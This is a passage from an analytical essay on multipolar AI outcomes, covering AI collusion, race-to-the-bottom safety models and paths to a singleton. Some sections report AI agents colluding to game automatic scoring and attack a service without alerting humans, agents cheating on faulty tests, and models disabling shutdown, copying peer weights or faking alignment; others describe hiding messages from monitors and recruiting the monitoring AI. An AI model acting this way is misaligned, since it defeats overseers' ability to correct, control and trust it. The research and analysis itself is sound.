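Bostrom had already considered alliances in *The Future of Human Evolution*, in a section headed "Detour". He asked whether a general war over resources would wipe out the eudaemonic agents, who value conscious and enjoyable lives for their own sake and are less efficient as a result. Intelligent agents can form strategic alliances, unlike plants and animals, where an ecologist would expect the less efficient of two kinds competing for the same niche to die out. Bostrom saw no reason why all the eudaemonic agents should end up on the same side, and he expected shifting alliances that included both eudaemonic agents and their more efficient rivals.

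He also thought advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance by letting others scan their minds and using technology to control their own motivation. When war broke out, the emerging coalitions would bargain for agents who had not yet joined one. Some eudaemonic agents might strike a good deal with the coalition that went on to win, and they would then be safe for good because no member could change sides afterwards.

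Bostrom did not recommend this route. Everyone would pay for weapons and protection, and many might die. The argument also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everybody, which he admitted was a large assumption. An alliance that won everywhere would become a singleton, so the rivalry would be temporary.

The passage is only partly encouraging for humans. It shows that agents with very different goals could have reason to protect one another, even in a war. But Bostrom's eudaemonic agents can offer the coalition something useful and prove they will stay loyal, while biological humans might be able to do neither. In that case, humans would need an ally willing to bargain for them.

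### The case for safety in numbers

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that in a world with many superintelligences, humans would probably have allies among them. In their draft on the polarity problem, they imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They add that humans might have some influence even with few friendly AIs, as small states do by joining coalitions.

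Whether a minority of AIs that care about humans could protect them depends largely on whether the other AIs unite. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, of which ten care about humans. If the other 90 unite, the ten are badly outnumbered and could be powerless. But if the 90 split into two hostile blocs of 45, whichever bloc the ten join will have a majority, so the ten can make human safety a condition of their support.

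Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could be "civilian casualties" of a long war between AIs. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. They tentatively prefer many AIs, but they make this judgement before modelling which outcome is likelier.

AIs can check one another only if more than one survives, and the draft's model of an attack makes this depend on three lengths of time. The first AI to become powerful prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defence. The first wins if

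attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, it is ready 18 days after the first AI begins planning. Both survive if the attack takes 30 days to prepare, but if it takes 6, the second AI is beaten before it can start on a defence. The formula omits the length of the takeoff because the model assumes that both AIs need the same time for it. Several AIs could therefore survive a fast takeoff, or only one a slow takeoff.

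Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack will often be quicker than defence, at least in computer security when neither side spends much. Suppose a system has 100 equally obscure flaws and each side finds one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and repairs 95 of the flaws, an attack on a randomly chosen flaw fails 95% of the time. Heavy spending on defence may therefore help several AIs survive, although it doesn't determine whom they will protect.

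### Why the others might unite

AIs that do not share human values will probably not share one another's values either. Humans could therefore try to play them off against each other, for example by having them inspect one another's work and rewarding any that exposes a plot. Critics expect the AIs to unite anyway.

One argument that rival AIs would combine against humans is that better reasoners reason more alike. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the same café without a phone call, because each can guess where the other will go. Very advanced AIs might predict one another far more accurately and settle on a common plan without communicating. Humans could not take part, because they could neither follow the reasoning nor convince the AIs that they would act on it.

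The AIs might also hand all their resources to the kind of jointly built AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and have it pursue a weighted mixture of the AIs' goals. If humans could tell whether such an AI would also serve human interests, they could probably have built a trustworthy one in the first place and would not need the plan.

Human supervisors might try to prevent collusion by monitoring communication between AIs. But the AIs could hide messages in slight variations of ordinary text or code that only another very capable AI would notice. Developers could use another AI to look for such messages, but the colluding AIs might use those messages to recruit it.

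A less exotic argument is that powerful rivals usually talk to one another far more than to weaker parties. When a weak party offers one of them a deal, that rival can tell the others about it to get better terms from them, and they can then beat the offer. This is how the four AIs in the earlier example outbid the humans' reward. It requires only that the AIs bargain more often and more precisely than humans can, not that they be loyal to one another.

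These arguments apply best to AIs far beyond human ability. Nobody can reliably read the goals of today's trained models from the billions of numbers that make them up. An AI that showed its code to a partner could also keep a hidden copy of itself with other plans. Even AIs that could predict each other's reasoning exactly might fail to cooperate because they disagreed over how to divide the gains. AIs partly aligned with humans may find human interests the easiest thing to agree on and form their own coalition. The plan to use rivalry therefore looks most promising early on, while humans can still observe the AIs and offer them something they want.

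K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats collusion as a problem designers can avoid. Drexler means AI systems that answer questions or do limited jobs, rather than independent powers with their own territory. Developers can give such systems different training and different information. They can ask some to propose solutions and others to find faults, and they can keep them from remembering earlier exchanges, so that no system can reward another for past cooperation.

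This design works better with more critics, because one honest critic can expose a false answer. Suppose each critic has an independent 90% chance of going along with a deception. Ten critics will all stay silent about 35% of the time, but thirty will do so only about 4% of the time. If all thirty are copies of one model, however, the chance may stay close to 90%. Drexler's approach therefore needs systems that really differ from one another, and humans who control what each system can see and do.

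### What existing systems have done

Competing AI systems can already end up cooperating at a third party's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures among AI systems into conflict, collusion, and miscoordination, in which systems with the same goals fail to cooperate. Its examples of collusion include pricing software at German petrol stations. The stations compete for customers, but each earns more, at drivers' expense, if prices stay high, and software can learn this without anyone agreeing to fix prices. Petrol pricing is an unusually easy case for collusion because every station can see its rivals' prices and respond within minutes.

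The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 involved far more capable systems. The most detailed account of their behaviour is a report from the AI-testing organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass anyway, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find this out.

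The agents showed a lot of what looked like solidarity. METR found hardly any free-riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Several of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances of passing. In terms of the earlier example, they had almost nothing to gain by obeying, and nobody had offered them a reward for informing on the others.

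The agents rarely checked one another. Most realised that the attack went beyond their assignment, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. But METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would is about 6 in a million, so either the chance per agent was much lower than 1% or the agents were far from independent.

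Trust was also more of a problem for the agents than theories about mutual inspection suggest, although hundreds of them still managed to work together. Anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages. One agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step.

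The incident is weak evidence about rivals, because one developer made all the agents. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared an objective, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The agents were much more like the five copies with one goal than the five separate partners. The incident does suggest that a developer cannot get independent checks just by running many copies of one model.

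The investigation itself relied heavily on one AI to check others. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule this out.

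### How models influence and protect one another

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested more directly how AIs respond to one another's behaviour. They put three AI agents in a team with a fourth whose messages they had scripted. Each of the three had a programming task with a faulty test, so no honest solution could pass. In some teams, the fourth agent announced that it had cheated to pass and that everyone did this. In others, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. In the rest, it said nothing. The experiment covered seven models and 420 teams, and all three agents in a team were copies of the same model.

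Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after hearing from the cheat, 62.9% after hearing nothing and 55.7% after hearing from the honest agent. The honest agent's message therefore reduced cheating more than the cheat's message increased it. After the cheat's message, agents that cheated were about four times as likely to describe cheating as normal.

The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. In those teams, agents discussed their tasks in the chat twice as much, although their instructions forbade it. Ozer and colleagues found that the fourth agent's message affected only models whose behavior was not already settled. They note that in an earlier study of the same seven models, two never cheated and one always did.

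If models also differ this much in their willingness to report one another, that would support Drexler's case for variety. If five AIs from different developers had to keep a secret, and one of them would report it 90% of the time, the secret would survive only 10% of the time even if the other four never reported it.

Models may also protect one another from humans. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper, tested systems from several American and Chinese developers and found that every model sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. Some disabled shutdown processes, put deliberate errors in their answers or pretended to be aligned. Some copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to another location. The tests do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. But an AI that protects its peers without being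 rewarded for it would need a larger reward to inform on them.

None of the models in these experiments could win anything like the prize in the five-AI example. A model that reports a peer for cheating on a programming task might still join that peer in a plot that was likely to succeed. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect this from a model that is hiding its goals, because it can earn human trust by reporting small offences and gives up little by doing so.

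## The race to build the first superintelligence and what remains if nobody wins outright

Developers are more likely to notice that an AI is hiding its goals if they test it for longer, but a rival can use that time to get ahead. Developers who fear coming second may release a system they know is risky, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. This danger comes from the competition between developers, so it could arise whatever goals the AI has.

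### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Some early writers argued that governments could never slow AI down because they compete with one another, citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined where that comparison fails, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) extended the argument.

The first five nuclear powers tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not use its four-year lead to stop the others. Shulman and Armstrong thought even a few months' lead in an intelligence explosion could matter much more, because it might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

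AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the risk of accidents. Manhattan Project scientists calculated that a nuclear test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a large risk of global catastrophe. An AI accident would threaten everyone, but whoever came first would get most of the benefits of doing so. Shulman and Armstrong added that the states most optimistic or careless about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

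They concluded that states would gain more from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one but would find the AI treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might also be too strong to punish afterwards.

### How the race model works

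Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. It first appeared as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and came out in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. The model has these variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, **μ**.
- **s** is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
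- **e** is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is its capability c minus its level of precautions s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

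The value of μ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and a slight cut in safety can decide the race. If μ is large, a weak team cannot catch up even by abandoning all precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, and found that it depends on what the teams know.

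**No information.** Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the expected gain is ε × e × s/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. Setting the gain equal to this cost gives

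s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought that this case resembled AI research at the time, since people knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

**Private information.** If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses

s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams make up for their disadvantage by taking more risks, but the most capable team still wins.

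**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning is then worth s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team gives up if losing is worth at least as much, so the leader can afford a safety level of

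s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the same leader accepts 40%.

### Two teams and five

Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and μ = 1. Without information, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With private information, each team sets its safety level to half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67%. With public information, the chance is again 67%, because the average gap between two random capabilities is one third.

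| Teams and enmity (μ = 1) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. When the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

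Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams that know nothing are the safest, because none knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Whether private or public information is worse depends on enmity and μ. They suggested building trust between teams, merging projects and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

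### The winner at the end of the race

In the model, many teams compete to build the first AI, and only the winner remains afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues noted that only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster, because the losing teams' systems never come into use, even if they might have been far more dangerous. This makes sense if the winner has a decisive strategic advantage and can stop everyone else. In a multipolar outcome, the second team may still have a good business, and it may also finish its own unsafe AI.

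The model can already represent a valuable second place. If each loser receives a fraction k of the winner's payoff, the effective enmity is 1 − k. With two teams, no information and μ = 0.5, each team chooses s = 0.25 if the loser gets nothing, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the chance falls to 50%, and if it gets three quarters as much, both teams choose full safety. A better second place therefore weakens the incentive to cut safety in the model, but it is only a conjecture that real developers would feel less enmity if second place were more valuable. A government, for example, may care less about income than about what a hostile winner would do to it.

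Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a deliberate way of sharing the prize. Under a windfall clause, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, developers promise to give away a share τ of any extremely large profits from AI. If w measures how bad a firm considers such a donation, on a scale where keeping the money is 0 and a disaster is 1, enmity shrinks to

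e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × w)

For example, if e = 0.5, w = 0.4 and firms pledge half of the windfall, effective enmity falls to about 0.31. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. If firms pledge all of it, they have no reason to race, so they choose full safety. Bova and colleagues found that with two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, even this pledge makes both better off in expectation as long as w is no more than about 0.4.

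They acknowledged that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. The clause is therefore easier to enforce if nobody wins outright, although the gains would also be less concentrated in that case.

### Several unsafe systems in turn

Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens if the losers also deploy their AIs, but the two-team case without information is easy to extend. Suppose the first team still gets the larger reward, the second deploys its AI soon afterwards, and a failure of either one destroys everything. If the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the two safety levels. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

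s = μ × (2 − e) ÷ (2 × e)

Each team's safety level is 2 − e times the original, up to full safety. Teams take more care because their precautions now matter even if they come second. At e = 1 the level stays the same, because the loser gets nothing in any case and so has no reason to protect the outcome.

Without a single winner, teams may take more care, but disaster can still become more likely because there are two chances of it. With e = 0.8 and μ = 0.8, each team raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6, but the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 64%. If μ is 1.2 instead, safety rises from 0.75 to 0.9 and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to 19%.

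These results assume that the two systems fail independently. If the second team copied the first, both AIs might share a flaw, and deploying the second would add little risk. Early failures might also be less than total disasters and frighten everyone into taking more care, but this is conjecture.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects such warnings to fail because the winner would still take everything. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy an AI that might ruin both of them. Ruin would harm the player that waits as much as the one that deploys, so its severity cancels out when they compare the two options. The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Guaranteeing the second player a large enough share of the prize would eliminate this region, as would a large enough private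 liability for unsafe deployment.

The cancellation requires the strong assumption that a player faces the same chance of ruin whether it waits or deploys. If waiting made ruin less likely, a bigger catastrophe would give the player a stronger reason to wait. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

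It also matters whether a disaster harms everyone or only the developer that caused it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models the race as a game in which developers earn income throughout and the first to finish wins a large prize. Two safe developers expect 59 each. A developer that ignores safety against a safe rival gets 121.6, unless it loses everything in a disaster. Mutual safety is stable only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5%. Mutual recklessness is stable up to 92.1%, because a developer that switched to safety alone would get only 5.4. Between those figures, either outcome can last, and developers' expectations of one another may decide which occurs.

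### Labs that all stay in business

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race in which every lab keeps a base value unless there is a catastrophe, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chances of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Every lab's AI adds to the risk of catastrophe, whether or not that lab wins.

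In this model, labs hold safety spending constant and choose how fast to develop. Slowing down gives safety research more time, so an extra month of delay usually reduces the total hazard. Gan calls this reduction V, the value of a month. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the extent to which early arrival decides the contest, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would accept the delay at 0.25%, since it would count all of the hazard and some lab would get the prize anyway.

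| Three labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with early arrival half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| No reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

The prize in Gan's baseline is three times a lab's base value, so a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. If the prize only equaled the base value, a loser would have half as much as the winner, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Making early arrival half as decisive would have the same effect, because the equilibrium condition depends on κ and π only through their product.

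Even with no reward for arriving first, the risk is 12% instead of 6%, because each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates and the other two bear the rest. The 2013 model has no such effect when enmity is zero, since each team then values a safe outcome equally, whoever achieves it, and gains nothing from speed. In Gan's model, labs still want to arrive early because they discount later income. So some loss of caution can remain when nobody wins outright, or even when coming first brings no prize.

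Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted κ until racing labs spent the assumed half of their computing power on research. The table therefore compares incentives within one scenario and does not estimate the actual danger. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest explains about 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the baseline. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

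Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. These figures assume that adding a lab does not change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, the firms in their model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

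### Watching a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits until a disaster ends both businesses. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and only further development by the leading firm creates risk. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to keep developing regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

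If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, because a firm that stops at the limit knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster. Knowing that a rival has stopped can thus end the race. This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous, because that finding is about knowing how capable a rival is, which can intensify the race.

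Even the second kind of information can backfire. If the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection may tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. If detection is faster still, stopping becomes stable again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety improves at a steady rate, and there is risk only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at three quarters of their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety reduces profit growth by 5 percentage points, to 15% a year. Both firms are better off keeping to that pace if racing is as dangerous as a constant annual hazard above 5%.

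Whether they do so depends on each firm's incentive to pull ahead. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels both are possible, so two firms in identical circumstances could either race or hold back. Hiding new capabilities until release makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

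### What AI companies did in 2026

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He said he thought so. *Racing to Ruin* reports that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

The next month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

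This resembles the public-information case, in which a leader takes more precautions when its advantage is larger. But Anthropic may also have believed that a less careful company would take its place. The 2013 model leaves out this reason because its teams differ only in capability. One policy change is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to measure enmity or the chance of disaster.

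The model does give a reason to value a firm safety pledge by one developer. With no information and e = μ = 1, the two teams each choose s = 0.5. If one commits to full safety, the other's best response is to raise its level to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to get ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The committed team wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. However, it would do even better by breaking its pledge once its rival had become more careful, so the pledge has to be hard to revise.

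Gan reaches a less encouraging result because, in the model, a lab's system is dangerous even if that lab loses the race. If one of the three labs created no hazard and the other two kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 60%. The other two slow down when one lab holds back a lot, but only partly. The value of one lab's restraint therefore depends heavily on whether the race has a single winner.

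In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Anthropic had committed on its own to admit outside evaluators and that Altman promised to do the same. Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate on the pace itself.

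Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its AI models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That delay does not contradict the race models, since none of them predicts that competition always prevents caution. Even at maximum enmity, the two teams in the first example choose a safety level of 0.5, not zero.

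The executives' statements are weak evidence about which model fits. A company that would stop if its rivals stopped has reason to endorse a general slowdown, but so does a company that would keep racing regardless, because it would still like its rivals to slow down. A company's behavior after confirming that its rivals have slowed would be much better evidence.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and predicts that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In his model of three labs, better safety work leads them to speed up. When all three raise safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from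 75% to 54%, but the share they devote to making AI more capable rises from 50% to 75%.

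## How a world of many AI systems could still end under one authority

Even if several developers reach superintelligence at about the same time, a single authority may emerge later. Bostrom thought a society of competing superintelligences might not last long, and he described how it could come under unified control in "Post-transition formation of a singleton?", the last part of his chapter on such societies in *Superintelligence*. People would then face the dangers of a single victor after all, some years, or perhaps only days, after superintelligence arrived.

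A world of many AI systems could come under one authority by conquest, if one power defeats or disarms the others. It could also happen by consolidation, if one power grows or absorbs its rivals without a war until nobody can oppose it. Or the powers could set up a common authority by treaty.

### The singleton hypothesis

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom gave a historical argument for what he called the singleton hypothesis, the view that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. People have formed ever larger political groups, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. Catastrophes can hasten this, as when the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance, communication and lie detection would help an authority govern the whole world, although cryptography might hinder one that relies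 on strong central control.

The trend toward larger political unions is only modest evidence that one authority will emerge. Many earlier unions formed against a common enemy, which a world government would not have, and large empires have also broken up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that machine intelligence would change much of what determines the size of firms and states, which might make possible unions that are now out of reach. He conceded that the same changes might cause fragmentation instead, but thought the greater uncertainty was itself a reason to consider a singleton more likely.

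### A second breakthrough

Conquest becomes more likely if another large technological jump follows the first superintelligences. Bostrom called this a second transition. It might come when emulations work out how to build self-improving AI, or from nanotechnology or a weapon nobody has imagined.

Suppose two projects become superintelligent three days apart, and neither can subdue the other. If research then runs a thousand times faster than human scientists could do it, three days of research equals about eight years of human work. A weapon that would have taken humans five years to develop takes less than two days, so the leader can finish it before the follower becomes superintelligent.

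Bostrom noted that this advantage disappears if espionage speeds up as much as research. Stealing a design might once have taken two months, but at a thousand times the speed it would take about an hour and a half. For the advantage to last, a second transition therefore has to be fast compared with everything else happening at the time, including espionage.

He also thought a leader would be more willing to attack at this stage. Its decision makers would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so they would understand their options better than the governments of 1945 did. Digital minds can also keep backups, so an attacker that lost nine tenths of its population could restore it. An attacker that planned to live for billions of years might also accept having to rebuild its power stations.

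If one power conquered the others, most of the main argument would apply again. Only the victor's own goals would then stop it from taking what humans own, and its rule could become permanent. Two dangers would return even before a conquest, because the prospect of one gives each power reason to hide its preparations, as in the treacherous turn, and to test the new technology less carefully than it would without rivals.

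### Copies that accept deletion

Many AI systems can come under one authority only if some organisation can keep growing without becoming unmanageable. Large human organisations spend a lot of effort on supervision because their members have aims of their own. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that emulations could avoid much of this effort. He uses the term **superorganism** for a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims.

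Deletion is useful because an emulation would get tired and bored, as the original person did. A superorganism could save a member's state when that member is working at its best. For each short task, it would start a fresh copy from that state, then delete the copy to free the computer. Suppose an emulation works eight hours out of every 24, at an average of 60% of its peak rate. That is 4.8 hours of peak work a day. A series of fresh copies on the same computer provides 24 hours of peak work, five times as much. If each copy runs for an hour, the computer runs 8,760 copies a year.

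Shulman expected a severalfold gain for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, a copy could first learn what it needed to know, and the group would then save it again. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment, so employers could not easily get the same gain from them.

Deletion would also make experiments on minds practical. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one member by different methods, use the most successful copy as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or surgery, although Shulman expected most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. He thought these experiments might matter more than using fresh copies because their benefits accumulate. If each round raises productivity by 1%, 70 rounds double it.

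The same methods could produce copies with trusted motives. The group could put a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged temptations while monitoring its software. Every new copy would start with the loyalties the tests had revealed. Experience might change those loyalties, but members could agree to be deleted before that happened.

A superorganism could also protect its inventions without courts. A company that sells an improved worker has to stop customers and the worker itself from making unlimited copies, which would drive the price down. Members of a superorganism would choose not to make such copies, because they want the group to keep its profits.

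### Why such groups might spread

Shulman thought some people already hold views that would make them suitable members. He cited a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken night. Shulman acknowledged that the survey is imperfect evidence because it concerned a person's successor rather than a sibling copied from the same original. Other members might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

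Competition would then favour these groups. In the earlier example, each copied lawyer eventually earns only the $2,000 a year that its computer costs to rent. A superorganism whose members each produce 10% more can offer $2,200 for the same computer. An emulation that lives on its own wages cannot match the offer, so it loses its hardware.

A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubted that it could maintain a ban alone for long. If economies double every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their bans to keep up.

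Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For attackers who care about their own survival, that means a 90% chance of death each. For a superorganism, the loss resembles the routine deletion and replacement of its members, since it can build new hardware with the spoils of war and fill it with copies. Regrowing from a tenth of its size would take about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks if the population doubles every three weeks. An enemy could deter such a group only by threatening something it could not replace, such as every stored copy of its members.

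Hanson was not persuaded. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that successful species and organisations enforce loyalty much more strongly on small scales than on large ones. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

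Hanson also expected a group that relied on fresh copies of a single mind to innovate less. One copy may become an excellent accountant and another an excellent engineer, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned, so the best all-round copy may be worse at each job than the specialist in that job. He thought emulations could get most of the benefits of such a group more easily through property, contracts and trade. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

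Bostrom's partial answer to the problem of skills was that a superorganism could give copies of one versatile person different training and keep them all as members, although they would still share the same natural talents. He also thought the essential feature was a common goal, not common ancestry. Anyone who can give many AIs the same goal can build something like a superorganism, even if they can't freely choose the goal. Shulman's 2010 talk at the Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, likewise applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

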